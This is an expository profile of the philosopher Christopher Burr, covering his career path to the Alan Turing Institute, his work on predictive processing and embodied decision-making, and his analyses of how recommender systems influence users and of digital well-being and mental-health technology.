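# Christopher Burr: from the philosophy of cognitive science to AI assurance at the Alan Turing Institute

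## Burr's posts, collaborators and current role

Christopher Burr is a philosopher of cognitive science and artificial intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He trained in philosophy at Exeter and Bristol, worked for about a year in a computer science department, and then studied the ethics of digital technology at the Oxford Internet Institute. He joined the Turing in about 2020, and in January 2026 his title there was Senior Researcher in Trustworthy Systems.

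His main research subject has changed at each stage of his career. In his doctorate he studied how the body shapes decisions, working within predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error in those predictions. Between 2017 and early 2020 he studied how intelligent software agents (programs, such as recommender systems, that learn and choose actions in pursuit of a goal) influence people's choices, and how digital technologies affect how well people's lives go, a topic known as digital well-being. At the Turing he has mostly worked on how the makers of a system can justify the claim that it is fair, explainable or otherwise trustworthy. For this he adapts the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting.

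### Exeter and Bristol, 2005–2018

Burr studied philosophy at the University of Exeter from 2005 to 2008 and graduated with a first-class degree. He then earned a master's with distinction in the history and philosophy of science at the University of Bristol (2009–11). Burr gives the fullest record of this period, including how his subsequent doctorate was funded, in a CV from his Oxford years.

That money came from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research. It covered three years of fees, living costs and research expenses, as part of *Epistemic Utility Theory: Foundations and Applications* (2013–16), a project led by the Bristol philosopher Richard Pettigrew. Epistemic utility theory applies decision theory to belief. Decision theorists score actions by how good their outcomes are. Pettigrew and others in this field score a person's degrees of belief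 by how close they come to the truth, and then ask which rules of rational belief follow from wanting a good score. If it rains, someone who was 90% confident of rain scores better than someone who was 60% confident, but if it stays dry, the more confident person scores worse.

Burr's own thesis, *Embodied Decisions and the Predictive Brain*, was some way from that programme. He shared Pettigrew's interest in decision theory, though, and still listed it among his specialisms at Oxford. Andy Clark of Edinburgh and Samir Okasha of Bristol examined the thesis on 14 December 2016. Clark was a natural choice because he is among the best-known advocates of both predictive processing and embodied cognition, a family of views on which the body, as well as the brain, plays an essential part in thinking. The examiners asked for no corrections, and Bristol awarded the degree in 2017.

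From 2014 to 2017 Burr also taught in the philosophy department. He led more seminar groups in the philosophy of mind than in any other subject, and lectured on predictive processing and the extended mind, the hypothesis that objects such as notebooks and phones can form part of a person's thinking. His ethics teaching included six groups on a course about death, dying and disease. He trained with SAPERE, a British society that promotes philosophy in schools, and ran philosophical discussions over twelve weeks with a class of nine- and ten-year-olds at a Bristol primary school. Teaching people outside universities later became a larger part of his job.

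In 2017 he moved to Bristol's computer science department as a postdoctoral research associate. There he worked with the computer scientist Nello Cristianini on thinkBIG, another ERC-funded project, on the ethical and epistemological problems that arise as societies use more AI and big data. The subject of his talks changed too, from embodied decisions in Frankfurt and St Andrews in 2016 to "Intelligent Agents and the Control of Human Choice Behaviour" at a 2017 Leeds conference on the philosophy and theory of AI.

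During this short post, Burr, Cristianini and James Ladyman, a Bristol philosopher of science, published an analysis of how intelligent software agents interact with their users. Burr and Cristianini also wrote a paper on whether machines can read our minds. In June 2018 Burr helped to organise two thinkBIG workshops at Cumberland Lodge in Windsor, one of them on the ethical and social challenges of AI. He also kept up his older interests, and at the time of the CV he had papers in progress on the experience of pain and on folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires.

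### Oxford, 2018–2021

Burr held two positions at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford that studies how the internet and related technologies affect society. The institute's profile of him as a former member of staff, *Dr Christopher Burr*, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher from October 2018 to January 2020 and a research associate from March 2020 to March 2021.

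Burr worked on a project on the ethics of digital well-being with Luciano Floridi, then Oxford's professor of the philosophy and ethics of information, and Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher of digital ethics. The project covered self-tracking devices, sensors that measure well-being in new ways, and machine-learning systems that automate or bypass parts of mental healthcare, such as diagnosis. Burr continued to work on mental healthcare, which was the subject of the first grant he led at the Turing.

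Burr's earliest recorded policy work also dates from his time at Oxford. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, he advised policy makers working with the Department of Health and Social Care and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that advised ministers on data and AI.

### The Alan Turing Institute, from about 2020

Burr's published profiles give no exact date for his move to the Turing, but the affiliations on his papers narrow it down. On the preprint of a literature review, *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being* (Burr, Taddeo and Floridi, 2020), Taddeo and Floridi listed both Oxford and the Turing, while Burr listed only Oxford. His two senior colleagues were therefore affiliated with the institute before he was. Later that year, Burr and Floridi each listed both affiliations in the introductory chapter of a book of essays they edited, also called *The Ethics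 of Digital Well-Being* (Burr and Floridi, 2020).

By the time the book came out in August 2020, Burr was a senior research associate at the Turing. His main Oxford post had ended in January, so he most likely started at the Turing in the first half of 2020 and kept the Oxford associateship alongside it for a year. Some later profiles date the Oxford post to 2018–19, which would allow a slightly earlier start, but the Oxford dates are more precise and come from the employer.

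His next title was Ethics Fellow. It appears in an undated entry on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, and in *AI and the Public Sector*, a podcast interview from Are You A Robot? that probably dates from 2022. The interview lasted more than an hour and covered topics including AI in health and defence, partnerships between the state and private companies, and the signs of a dubious AI product.

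By May 2024 he had become Senior Researcher in Trustworthy Systems in the institute's Tools, Practices and Systems programme. The earliest firm evidence for the title is the University of Glasgow's *Christopher Burr* (2024), a speaker's biography from 29 May 2024. The promotion may have come a year or more earlier, because his author profile at The Conversation, a news site written by academics, gives the new title but describes a 2023 project as still to come. However, someone could have updated the title without revising the rest of the profile.

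Both profiles also list Burr as the leader of the Innovation and Impact Hub of the Turing Research and Innovation Cluster in Digital Twins. A digital twin is a virtual model of a physical system, such as a building or a human heart, that engineers or scientists update with data from the real system and use to predict its behaviour. The hub aims to make the technology available to more people by providing open tools and building a community of researchers from different disciplines.

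After working on other people's projects at Bristol, Burr has won several grants as project leader since 2021. The dates here come from the team's project page, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins (TEA-DT)*. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a programme of the state research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), funded his work on digital mental healthcare from July 2021 to June 2022. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the University of York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, funded his work on digital healthcare more widely from April to December 2023. Since February 2024 he has been principal investigator of the digital twins project, under BRAID, a UKRI programme on responsible AI. A biography for Burr's Edinburgh talk, Design Informatics' *BRAID x IDI Hybrid Seminar*, also names the Arts and Humanities Research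 Council, the part of UKRI that supports the humanities.

His collaborators changed along with the funders. At Bristol and Oxford they were mostly philosophers, with one computer scientist. The digital twins team includes Ibrahim Habli, professor of safety-critical systems at York, and Phillip Morgan, a legal scholar there. Its Turing members include Malvika Sharan, who works on open science, Michael Katell, an ethics fellow, and several research application managers. The York connection matters most because its safety engineers brought long experience of the assurance cases that Burr wanted to extend to ethics.

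Burr also leads the Turing Commons, one of the institute's main training projects. It is a website, a community and a collection of free teaching materials on the ethical and social issues around machine learning and other data-driven technologies. He and his colleagues intend it for all parts of society, not only researchers.

The list of bodies Burr has advised has grown since his time at Oxford. On The Conversation, it includes the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, the Council of Europe, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. On his home page, he adds the Ministry of Justice, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection. He does not say there what he advised or what officials did with his advice, so the lists are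 good evidence that he had contact with government but only weak evidence that he influenced it.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation supported the development of Burr's assurance platform. After the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, one of its senior policy advisers, Nuala Polo, joined the digital twins team.

Burr attributes his varied career to never having fitted a single department. He calls himself an interdisciplinary researcher, "as happy reading philosophy as I am writing Python", and complains that academics like to place one another inside "neat departmental boundaries". He also enjoys running design workshops with patients and members of the public.

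### The institute's restructuring and Burr's latest title

The Turing has changed a lot since Burr arrived. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a state funder, created it in 2015 as a national institute for data science. According to Third Sector's *The Alan Turing Institute*, it added AI to its remit in 2017 on the government's recommendation, and eight more universities joined later.

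In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair to demand that the institute refocus on defence, national security and "sovereign" capabilities, meaning technology that Britain can build and control for itself. Critics were meanwhile questioning whether the country needed the institute, and some called for the government to wind it down. Reviewers who later assessed the institute at the midpoint of its funding found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026), published on 30 November.

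The Alan Turing Institute's hiring reflects some of its new direction. In October 2026 it advertised a permanent post as *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at £96,000 to £115,000 a year. The post is in a directorate for fundamental research, not a defence team, and one vacancy cannot show how far the balance of research has moved.

Burr was still in his post in January 2026, half a year after Kyle's letter. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a digital twin of UK airspace, lists him among its authors as Senior Researcher in Trustworthy Systems, the latest dated statement of his title. The paper came out of Project Bluebird, in which the Turing, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, are building a virtual airspace for training and testing AI controllers. Its argument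 follows the structure of Burr's assurance method.

An older source, the University of Glasgow's *Christopher Burr* (2025), is the latest to describe him as leader of the digital twins hub. This biography was published on 29 July 2025 for a symposium that October. The organisers reused the wording of their 2024 page almost exactly, so it is weaker evidence for his role in 2025 than its date suggests.

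## Embodied decisions and the predictive brain

During his doctorate, Burr studied what the body contributes to perceiving and deciding. He used predictive processing to work out an alternative to a long tradition in psychology and economics that gives the body a minor part. In that tradition, the senses deliver information, the brain decides, and the muscles carry out the decision, a division Burr thought was wrong.

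### Predictive processing

In his thesis, *Embodied Decisions and the Predictive Brain* (2016), Burr describes a brain that holds a layered model of the causes of its sensory input. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. Higher layers track large, slow features of the world, such as which room one is in, and lower layers track small, fast ones, such as an edge crossing the retina. The signal sent back up is the prediction error, which is the difference between predicted and actual activity. A layer that predicts badly receives more error, and its model changes. This account, known as predictive processing, reverses much of the flow in the older view of perception, in which the brain assembles a picture of the world from the signals that reach the senses.

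According to the theory, the brain weights each prediction error by its expected precision, which is the inverse of variance. A signal that varies widely therefore has little influence. In a noisy room, for example, lip-reading may be a better guide than hearing to what a friend is saying.

In an example with invented numbers, someone expects a mug to be 50 cm away, with a variance of 4, but it looks 60 cm away. In good light the visual signal has a variance of 1. The precisions are 0.25 for the prediction and 1 for the signal, so the signal gets 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the weight, and the estimate moves to 58 cm. In near-darkness the signal's variance rises to 16 and its precision falls to 0.0625, so it gets only 20% of the weight, and the same 10 cm error moves the estimate to 52 cm. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found a similar effect in the laboratory. When volunteers judged the width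 of a bar by sight and touch together, their estimates leaned towards the more reliable sense.

The brain can reduce a prediction error in two ways. In perceptual inference, it revises its prediction. In active inference, it keeps the prediction and moves the body until the input matches. To pick up the mug, the brain predicts the sensation of already holding it. The prediction is initially false, and error signals from the arm would normally correct it. The brain temporarily gives those signals less weight, so the prediction drives the muscles until it comes true. Clark's *Embodied Prediction* describes motor control as "just more top-down sensory prediction".

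Some of the best evidence Burr cites comes from experiments in which researchers lead people to expect a stimulus and then leave it out. Sensory areas of the brain respond anyway. This is hard to explain if those areas only react to input, but it makes sense if they signal prediction errors.

Such results support the existence of prediction errors, but they are far from establishing the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's claim that reducing these errors is the brain's only principle of operation. It is unclear what experiment could refute that claim. A well-known puzzle is why people do not stay in dark rooms, where nothing surprising happens. Defenders reply that hunger and thirst would soon produce errors, and that humans do not expect to live in the dark. This reply is reasonable, but it also shows how easily a theorist can defend the principle by assuming that an animal has a suitable expectation.

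Karl Friston is the neuroscientist behind the free energy principle, a more general mathematical version of the idea. He has since written, in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, that the brain looks "as if" it were interpreting its input with a model, and that this is a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations. So it seems best to treat the general principle as a framework and to test the particular models that scientists build within it. If the omission experiments had found no response, they would have counted against one of those models.

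### Hohwy's secluded mind

Hohwy, one of the theory's main philosophical defenders, argues from it in *The self-evidencing brain* that the mind is "inferentially secluded from the world" and confined to the skull, a conclusion Burr resisted. In the blog post *Prediction error minimization and embodiment*, Hohwy traced his view to a "Kantian gut feeling" that an explanation of the mind should appeal only to what happens after input reaches the senses.

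The argument relies on a concept from statistics, the Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that screens a system off from everything else, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. Hohwy places the brain's blanket at the sensory receptors and at the point, mainly in the spinal cord, where motor predictions leave the nervous system. The rest of the body is therefore outside. Burr reconstructs the argument in six steps:

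1. A Markov blanket creates an evidentiary boundary between a system's inner states and its surroundings.
2. Behind such a boundary, a system's model has to generate its own evidence, by successfully predicting the system's input. Hohwy calls this self-evidencing.
3. A self-evidencing brain must infer every external cause, including the state of its own body, from inside the boundary.
4. This boundary is also the boundary between mind and world.
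5. Predictive processing implies that the brain is self-evidencing.
6. The mind is therefore secluded, and it is neither embodied nor extended into the environment.

Hohwy illustrates self-evidencing, which sounds circular, with an everyday example. A householder sees footprints in the snow and infers that a burglar came in the night. If asked for evidence of a burglar, the householder can fairly point to the footprints, even though the burglar was meant to explain them.

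In his thesis, Burr is most critical of the fourth step. Friston accepts that an animal contains many Markov blankets, around its organs, its cells and the nuclei of its cells, so Hohwy needs a reason to treat the one around the nervous system as the edge of the mind. His reason is that the system worth singling out is the one that keeps prediction error lowest in the long run, which he thinks is the nervous system. But Burr points out that Friston uses a similar test and tentatively picks out the whole organism. Burr also cites Don Ross and James Ladyman, who doubt that science needs any single boundary around the mind. If they are right, the mathematics cannot settle the dispute, because someone must first choose where to draw the blanket.

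### "The Body as Laboratory"

Burr had been more accommodating in *The Body as Laboratory* (2016), a paper he wrote with Max Jones, then a fellow doctoral student at Bristol. Burr and Jones grant Hohwy's boundary but argue that the body still matters a great deal.

Burr and Jones begin by separating three claims made in the name of embodied cognition. One is that parts of the body outside the brain sometimes constitute thinking. They concede that this claim fails if predictive processing correctly defines mental function. Someone who counts on their fingers uses them to store a number, but fingers do not hold layered, probabilistic predictions.

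They also side with Hohwy in rejecting the claim that cognition needs no mental representations. They have reservations, because most layers of the model predict only other activity in the brain, so it is unclear which part of the model represents a chair. They want to keep the more moderate claim that thinking uses representations that draw on the same resources as perception and action. They are surprised that Hohwy says so little about this claim.

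Their own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain reduces prediction error partly by moving the body to obtain new input.
2. To do this well, it must predict how the input would change with different movements. When the eyes sweep to the right, for example, the scene shifts to the left.
3. These links between movement and sensation are more reliable than most other regularities. They hold in almost any setting, they are partly under the person's control, and evolution has had time to build them in. The sun rises every day, but whether anyone sees it depends on which way they are facing.
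4. Given the choice, an organism is likely to use its more reliable predictions.
5. The brain therefore represents the world largely through the results it would expect from its own possible actions.

A perceiver tests predictions with a body whose behaviour is well known, much as a scientist in a laboratory tests hypotheses with well-calibrated instruments. Someone who cannot tell whether a sound is coming from the television or the street, for example, can mute the television and listen. Burr and Jones add that the body can serve as an instrument only because it is outside the boundary, in the world that the brain is trying to predict, which makes their concession to Hohwy part of their case.

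The argument depends most on its third premise, which is supported by theoretical considerations, not measurements. The argument requires only that bodily regularities be more dependable than others, which is plausible even though bodies grow, tire and get injured.

Hohwy could accept much of this. He had written that inferences that rely on the body do not differ in type from those that don't, and Burr and Jones reply only that they differ in degree. More recently, Gadsby and Hohwy argued in *Predictive Processing and Body Representation* that the brain represents the body through the same general process it uses for everything else, without special systems. That is compatible with the body being unusually predictable. The remaining disagreement is about representation. For Burr and Jones, perceiving a chair means predicting what would follow from sitting on it or walking round it, and creatures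 with different bodies will perceive different things.

Others have refused to concede as much as Burr and Jones did. In *Busting out*, Clark rejects the inference from predictive brains to minds confined to the skull, and argues that such brains can take part in larger cognitive circuits. Regina Fabry, in *Transcending the evidentiary boundary*, also denies that predictive processing requires abandoning embodied approaches. Venter (2021), in *Toward an Embodied, Embedded Predictive Processing Account*, treats the body as a constituent of cognition, a claim Burr and Jones had given up. Hohwy has also widened his emphasis, and in *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026) he applies self-evidencing to the whole human agent, who actively seeks sensory evidence for a model of self and world.

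### Choosing while moving

In a paper with the same title as his thesis, Burr (2017) applied these ideas to decisions. One of his examples fits the traditional, serial view that people perceive, then deliberate, then act. A commuter can drive through the city, which takes 24 minutes in heavy traffic and 14 in light traffic, or take a longer road, which takes 18 minutes in heavy traffic and 17 in light. If the chance of heavy traffic is 30%, the city route takes 17 minutes on average and the longer road 17.3, so the commuter should drive through the city.

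Few everyday choices come with a list of options. A tired writer near lunchtime has to work out what the options are (eat, make coffee, carry on) as well as choose between them, and the situation may change in the meantime. The philosopher Susan Hurley used the term "classical sandwich" for the view that perception, cognition and action happen in sequence, with cognition as the filling.

Burr prefers the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's hypothesis that the brain starts to prepare several actions at once, in the regions that also control movement. These partly prepared actions inhibit one another, while other regions bias this competition, for example by predicting rewards. The brain reaches a decision when one action suppresses the rest, without a central executive.

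The main evidence comes from recordings in monkeys. Experimenters showed the animals two places they might have to reach for, then removed the markers and made them wait. During the wait, cells in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, continued to code for both reaches. When a further cue indicated the correct one, activity for that reach grew and activity for the other fell. The recordings did not seem to fit a strategy in which the monkeys kept the two locations in a general-purpose memory and planned a movement only after the cue.

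This is good evidence that the brain can prepare two movements before it settles on one, but weaker evidence about where choosing happens. The monkeys didn't have to weigh up values, since the cue gave them the answer, and both options were arm movements.

Burr also uses computer models by Nathan Lepora and Giovanni Pezzulo to argue that deciding continues after movement has begun. In their serial model, deliberation ends before movement starts. In a parallel model, preparation for action begins while evidence is still coming in, which makes decisions faster but less accurate. Their "embodied choice" model also feeds the current movement back into the decision. For example, when a lion chases one of two gazelles, every stride towards one makes switching to the other harder, so the lion's movement helps to settle its choice. The embodied model did best on speed and accuracy in simulations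 of a two-option task, and it fitted human behaviour well.

Burr accepts that animals learn a good deal in advance about how much effort a movement will take. A critic might conclude that they need no such feedback, but the effort also depends on what the gazelles do next, which the lion cannot know beforehand.

Burr uses predictive processing to explain how possible actions compete. Each action corresponds to a sequence of predicted sensations, and precision weighting strengthens some predictions over others, so the brain doesn't need to calculate costs separately. To explain why one outcome is preferable to another, Burr suggests that some prediction errors reflect whether a result was better or worse than expected, and that signals from inside the body, such as hunger, help determine which actions matter now.

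### A slow decision: choosing a pension

Nearly all of this evidence concerns quick choices between movements. Cisek himself accepts that people make decisions unrelated to action, and that in those cases "the decision must be abstract". Burr applies his view to buying a house and booking a holiday. Choosing a pension is a harder case, because the results may be forty years away and the only movement may be ticking a box on a form.

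A literal competition between movements cannot explain this choice. Under Cisek's hypothesis, very different movements inhibit each other strongly, while similar ones can blend. Ticking either of two neighbouring boxes takes almost the same movement, even if one box stands for a cautious fund and the other for a risky one. The competition must therefore be between something more abstract than hand movements.

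The psychologist Demis Basso had raised a related problem for predictive processing. Predicting the feel of a mug in the hand can guide the arm because the prediction specifies what has to happen, but a prediction of a comfortable retirement specifies very little about the steps that lead to it.

Burr responds by spreading the decision out over time, arguing that clicking "Book Now" is a decision to book a holiday, not yet a decision to go on one. Similarly, a saver asks for a forecast, talks to an adviser, signs a form and then leaves the money alone for years. Each step constrains the next, through fees, promises or the prospect of regret. Feelings, deadlines and social customs narrow the options further. The saver may fear losses, for example, or join the scheme that colleagues use. Burr also takes up Pezzulo's suggestion that planning evolved from motor control, as brains became able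 to run through actions without performing them.

This partly explains how a saver gets from one step to the next and why so few might switch later. It does not explain how the saver compares the likely payouts of two funds, which looks much like the deliberation over represented options that Burr hoped to replace. Burr replies that habit and deliberation differ only in degree, depending on how much the action is driven by stored knowledge rather than current input. He admits that the idea "is at present incomplete" and says that explaining even some deliberate decisions this way would be an achievement. Burr and Jones also list planning and abstract thought among the things that predictive processing has yet to explain.

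Researchers have since developed active inference models that plan by inferring which course of action will best reduce uncertainty about future outcomes. These models give predictive processing a better answer to Basso, but they help Burr's embodied version less, because such a system could compare two pension funds without moving.

Burr returned to deliberate choice in a 2022 article on decision theory and folk psychology. He and his co-author argue that everyday ideas about beliefs and desires regulate how people decide, and that decision theory supplies new norms that can reshape those ideas.

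## How software influences choices and well-being

In his doctorate, Burr stressed that people often have to work out their options before they can choose between them. Online, a program frequently selects the options for them. A recommender system picks a few videos or articles from a vast catalogue, and the company behind it may earn more from some choices than from others. After his doctorate, Burr studied how this affects the people choosing.

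### A program whose reward depends on its user

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes this relationship with a simple framework. An intelligent software agent acts on its surroundings and uses the results to update its model of them. In the cases the paper discusses, the surroundings include a person, and the program's reward depends on whether that person clicks, buys or exercises. The program selects what to show, in what order and when. The user's response determines the reward and reveals something about the user's tastes, and the program updates its model before making the next selection.

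For each action a, the program's expected reward in the current situation is:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome s, and U(a, s) is what that outcome is worth to the program. The program picks the action with the highest total. Burr and his co-authors describe the user in the same way, with separate beliefs and values, although in practice both the program and the user rely on shortcuts. The formula resembles the option-by-option deliberation that Burr had hoped to replace, but he and his co-authors use it as an idealisation, to sort kinds of influence by the part of the user's decision that each one changes.

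Coercion removes some of the user's options or attaches conditions to them, as when a site makes people watch an advertisement before a video. Deception leaves the options unchanged but misleads the user about their value, as clickbait does. Burr and colleagues call all other influence persuasion and divide it into trading and nudging. In trading, the program offers something expected to benefit both sides, such as a relevant article in return for a click, or improves the deal with a discount. Nudging leaves the payoffs roughly unchanged and relies on predictable habits of thought, such as the tendency to accept whichever option is already ticked.

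The line between coercion and trading is less clear than these definitions suggest. Users who sit through an advertisement they can't skip are also trading their attention for the service, and they are free to leave. Burr and his co-authors admit that some cases are hard to classify, and cite a German antitrust case about whether Facebook had used its popularity to force people to accept its terms on personal data.

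### A worked example: the tutorial and the clip

Suppose a woman opens a video app to learn how to fix a dripping tap. The app can recommend a repair tutorial or a celebrity clip, and it gets 1 point if she clicks on either. She values the tutorial at 10 and the clip at −2, because the clip wastes her time. If she ignores the recommendation, both she and the app get 0. These numbers are invented.

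| Recommendation | Chance of a click | Program's expected reward | Value to her if she watches | Her expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 30% | 0.3 | +10 | +3 |
| Clip | 50% | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |

The program recommends the clip, which leaves her worse off than watching the tutorial or closing the app would. If she calculated perfectly, she would never click on it, so the 50% chance that she does must come from impulse or error. The recommendation would be a nudge if it used an exciting but honest picture, and deception if it used a title promising plumbing advice.

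If the tutorial's click rate were 60%, the program would recommend it and she would gain 6 points on average. That would be a trade, even though the program would still be maximizing clicks. Steering harms her when the option with the higher click rate is worse for her.

Feedback can widen the gap. If a month of celebrity clips forms a habit and raises the clips' click rate to 70%, the program's expected reward rises to 0.7 and her expected value falls to −1.4. A better title that doubled the tutorial's click rate to 60% would have changed the recommendation at the start, but it would not change it after that month.

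Burr and his co-authors call lasting changes of this kind second-order effects. A program can change what users believe by showing them a biased sample of the news, or what they value by rewarding a habit. If the woman came to value the clips at +1, the program would seem to benefit her. The model offers no way to decide whether to judge the program by her old tastes or her new ones.

### Evidence and remedies

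Burr and colleagues suspected that programs were often learning what people could not resist instead of what they wanted. They cite figures from Moment, an app that tracks phone use, and the campaign group Time Well Spent, which showed that people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook and that 64% regretted their use of it. They also cite a 2012 experiment, which Cristianini worked on, that modelled which headlines BBC readers clicked. When the researchers used the model to rank 33 news outlets by their appeal to those readers, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* came above the BBC.

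Both findings are consistent with the suspicion but don't establish it. People who install an app to track their phone use probably worry about it more than most. A BBC reader may enjoy an occasional lurid headline and still prefer the BBC for its reliability.

The evidence that tailored persuasion works was better. In studies of 3.5 million people, Sandra Matz and colleagues matched advertisements to personality and got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than with mismatched or untailored ones. The evidence that recommenders were polarising politics was mixed. One American study found that polarisation had grown most among people over 75, who used the internet least. Another, of 50,000 online news readers, linked social media and search engines both to more ideological segregation and to more contact with opposing views.

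One possible remedy was "inverse reward design", from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's group. A program designed this way treats its stated reward as an imperfect clue to what people want, and acts cautiously in unfamiliar situations. Burr and his co-authors doubted that caution would be enough, because behaviour reflects people's weaknesses as well as their goals. In the tap example, the woman's clicks suggest that she wants the clip, although the tutorial better fits her reason for opening the app.

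Burr and his co-authors also considered adding negative feedback, which weakens a habit. If the program took 0.25 off the clip's score after each viewing, the tutorial would score higher. For news, the equivalent might be an occasional article from the other side. Some people would not welcome this. Members of minority groups, for example, may value an online space where they can talk without hostile criticism. Companies that make their money from clicks also have little reason to reduce them, so Burr and his co-authors thought that regulation or a different business model might be necessary.

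They do not think every nudge reduces autonomy, which they understand broadly as the ability to govern one's own behaviour. A prompt to pause before sharing an angry story, for example, may strengthen autonomy. They recommend asking separately whether each nudge promotes or restricts the user's autonomy and whether it leaves the user better or worse off. A well-chosen default setting might restrict autonomy but still benefit the user.

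### Inferring traits from online behaviour

A program can steer people more effectively if it has information about them. In *Can Machines Read our Minds?*, Burr and Cristianini (2019) asked how much a machine could infer about people's traits and moods from samples of their behaviour. They reviewed 26 studies, published between 2005 and 2018, on subjects including personality, intelligence, political orientation and depression.

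Most of the studies used the same basic method:

1. Researchers obtain test scores or diagnoses for a large group of people.
2. They collect samples of the same people's behaviour, such as posts, typing patterns or eye movements.
3. A machine-learning algorithm finds patterns that link the behaviour to the scores.
4. The resulting model predicts the scores of new people from their behaviour alone, so they never take the test.

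In the best-known study, Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook "likes" of 58,466 people to predict their personal traits. Predicted scores correlated with test scores at 0.43 for openness to experience and 0.29 for conscientiousness, so the predictions accounted for about 18% and 8% of the variation between people. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. The model was better at predicting men's sexual orientation. Given a gay man and a straight man chosen at random, it would have rated the gay man as more likely to be gay 88% of the time.

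Other results were weaker, or held only in narrow conditions. A system that recognised emotions in photographs of faces was 96% accurate on the collection it was trained on, but 65% across different collections. Another study predicted political affiliation from Twitter with 91% accuracy for politicians, but 68% for users who showed a modest interest in politics. A model based on eye movements predicted openness less accurately than chance.

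Burr and Cristianini conclude that machines could infer such information for a variety of traits, but accept that many of the methods were not yet accurate enough for practical use. They chose the studies to illustrate a trend, so the review can't show how well such methods worked on average. The studies also predate today's large language models, so their figures are a poor guide to what software can infer now.

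The accuracy required depends on the use. An advertiser can profit from a weak correlation across millions of people, whereas a doctor choosing a treatment needs far more accuracy. Burr and Cristianini were most worried about what they call control, in which a machine continuously measures someone's mental state and acts to change it. Facebook researchers had already altered users' news feeds and found that this affected the emotions in their posts. If the machine measures the person's state incorrectly, its corrections can make matters worse, much as small steering errors grow when a driver reverses a trailer.

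Burr and Cristianini also argue that agreeing to a privacy policy is not adequate consent, because someone who shares a list of favourite films can't know what a model will later infer from it. People might also accept a better-chosen advertisement but not an attempt to manage their mood, so they want researchers and companies to examine each use separately instead of relying on one general principle.

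### What counts as digital well-being

At Oxford, Burr turned to the wider question of whether digital technologies make people's lives go better. In their thematic review of the literature, Burr and colleagues define digital well-being as the effect of these technologies on living a life that is "good for" the person who lives it. Later in 2020, Burr and Floridi edited a volume of essays on the same subject from several disciplines.

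The definition does not specify what makes a life good for someone. Some philosophers think it is pleasure, others think it is getting what one wants, and others think it is a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. The review says that no theory is generally accepted, and that designers who want to measure well-being have to assume one. It adds that a design for people with dementia may need a different standard from one for healthy children.

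Critics have found the whole field of digital well-being too vague. Dennis (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Digital Well-Being*, criticises the approaches of technology ethicists, charities and social media companies, and proposes a new framework. Montag and Elhai (2026), in *The jingle jangle fallacy in digital well-being research is hindering scientific progress*, call digital well-being a "blurry concept" and urge researchers to agree on what it means. Their title refers to the mistakes of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name (jingle) or different because their names differ (jangle).

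Burr and his co-authors have a partial answer, which is that different groups may need different measures. That would justify having several definitions but not leaving them unstated, and they themselves call for more precision in the review about what well-being consists of.

The review is more specific about risks. Monitoring can harm the people it is meant to help. For example, a study of British teachers linked digital performance management to stress, anxiety and depression. Apps that rely on outside rewards may change behaviour briefly without building lasting motivation. The review found that the evidence on social media and mental health was fragmented and that researchers disagreed. It recommends that designers consider ethics from the start and draw on self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic psychological need.

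Under the definition, the same mental health app could count as either improving or reducing a user's well-being. For example, a man with depression might use an app that scores his mood out of 100. He most wants to play music with his friends again, even if late nights mean some bad days. The app's reminders persuade him to go to bed early. His average score rises from 50 to 65, and he gives up the music. If well-being means feeling good, the app has improved it, but if it means living by his own priorities, the app has probably reduced it.

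The review also quotes the economist Amartya Sen's view that the freedom to choose one's life matters apart from its effect on well-being, so the app could wrong the man even if he were better off. Burr and Morley (2020), in *Empowerment or Engagement?*, add that patients may refuse treatment or pursue a recovery other than the outcome their healthcare provider measures. By that standard the app has failed him, because it put its score ahead of his goal.

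Burr and Morley argue that the most important choice is whether to begin a course of therapy, and that prompts to continue need not be paternalistic. This seems right as long as people can change their minds and turn the prompts off. But depression, as Burr and Morley note, can affect a person's ability to appreciate what information means for their own care. An app that simply followed the man's current wishes might therefore also let him down.

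### Mental health tools outside the clinic

In *Digital Psychiatry* (2020), a paper funded by Microsoft Research, Burr, Morley and colleagues use the title term for AI that assesses, diagnoses or treats mental health problems. They look mainly at its use by schools and universities, employers, financial firms, social media companies and the makers of well-being apps. Doctors have professional duties and rules that mostly don't apply to these organisations. For example, an employer whose software detects severe stress may acquire a duty to help but have no counsellors.

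The main risks they identify are reduced autonomy, unequal access to support, loss of privacy and trust, inflated rates of illness, and models that fail on people unlike those in the training data. Some of the harm could affect people who never asked for an assessment. Software that scores job interviews may mark down slow or quiet speech, which is sometimes a sign of social anxiety disorder. This could keep people out of jobs that would have been good for their mental health.

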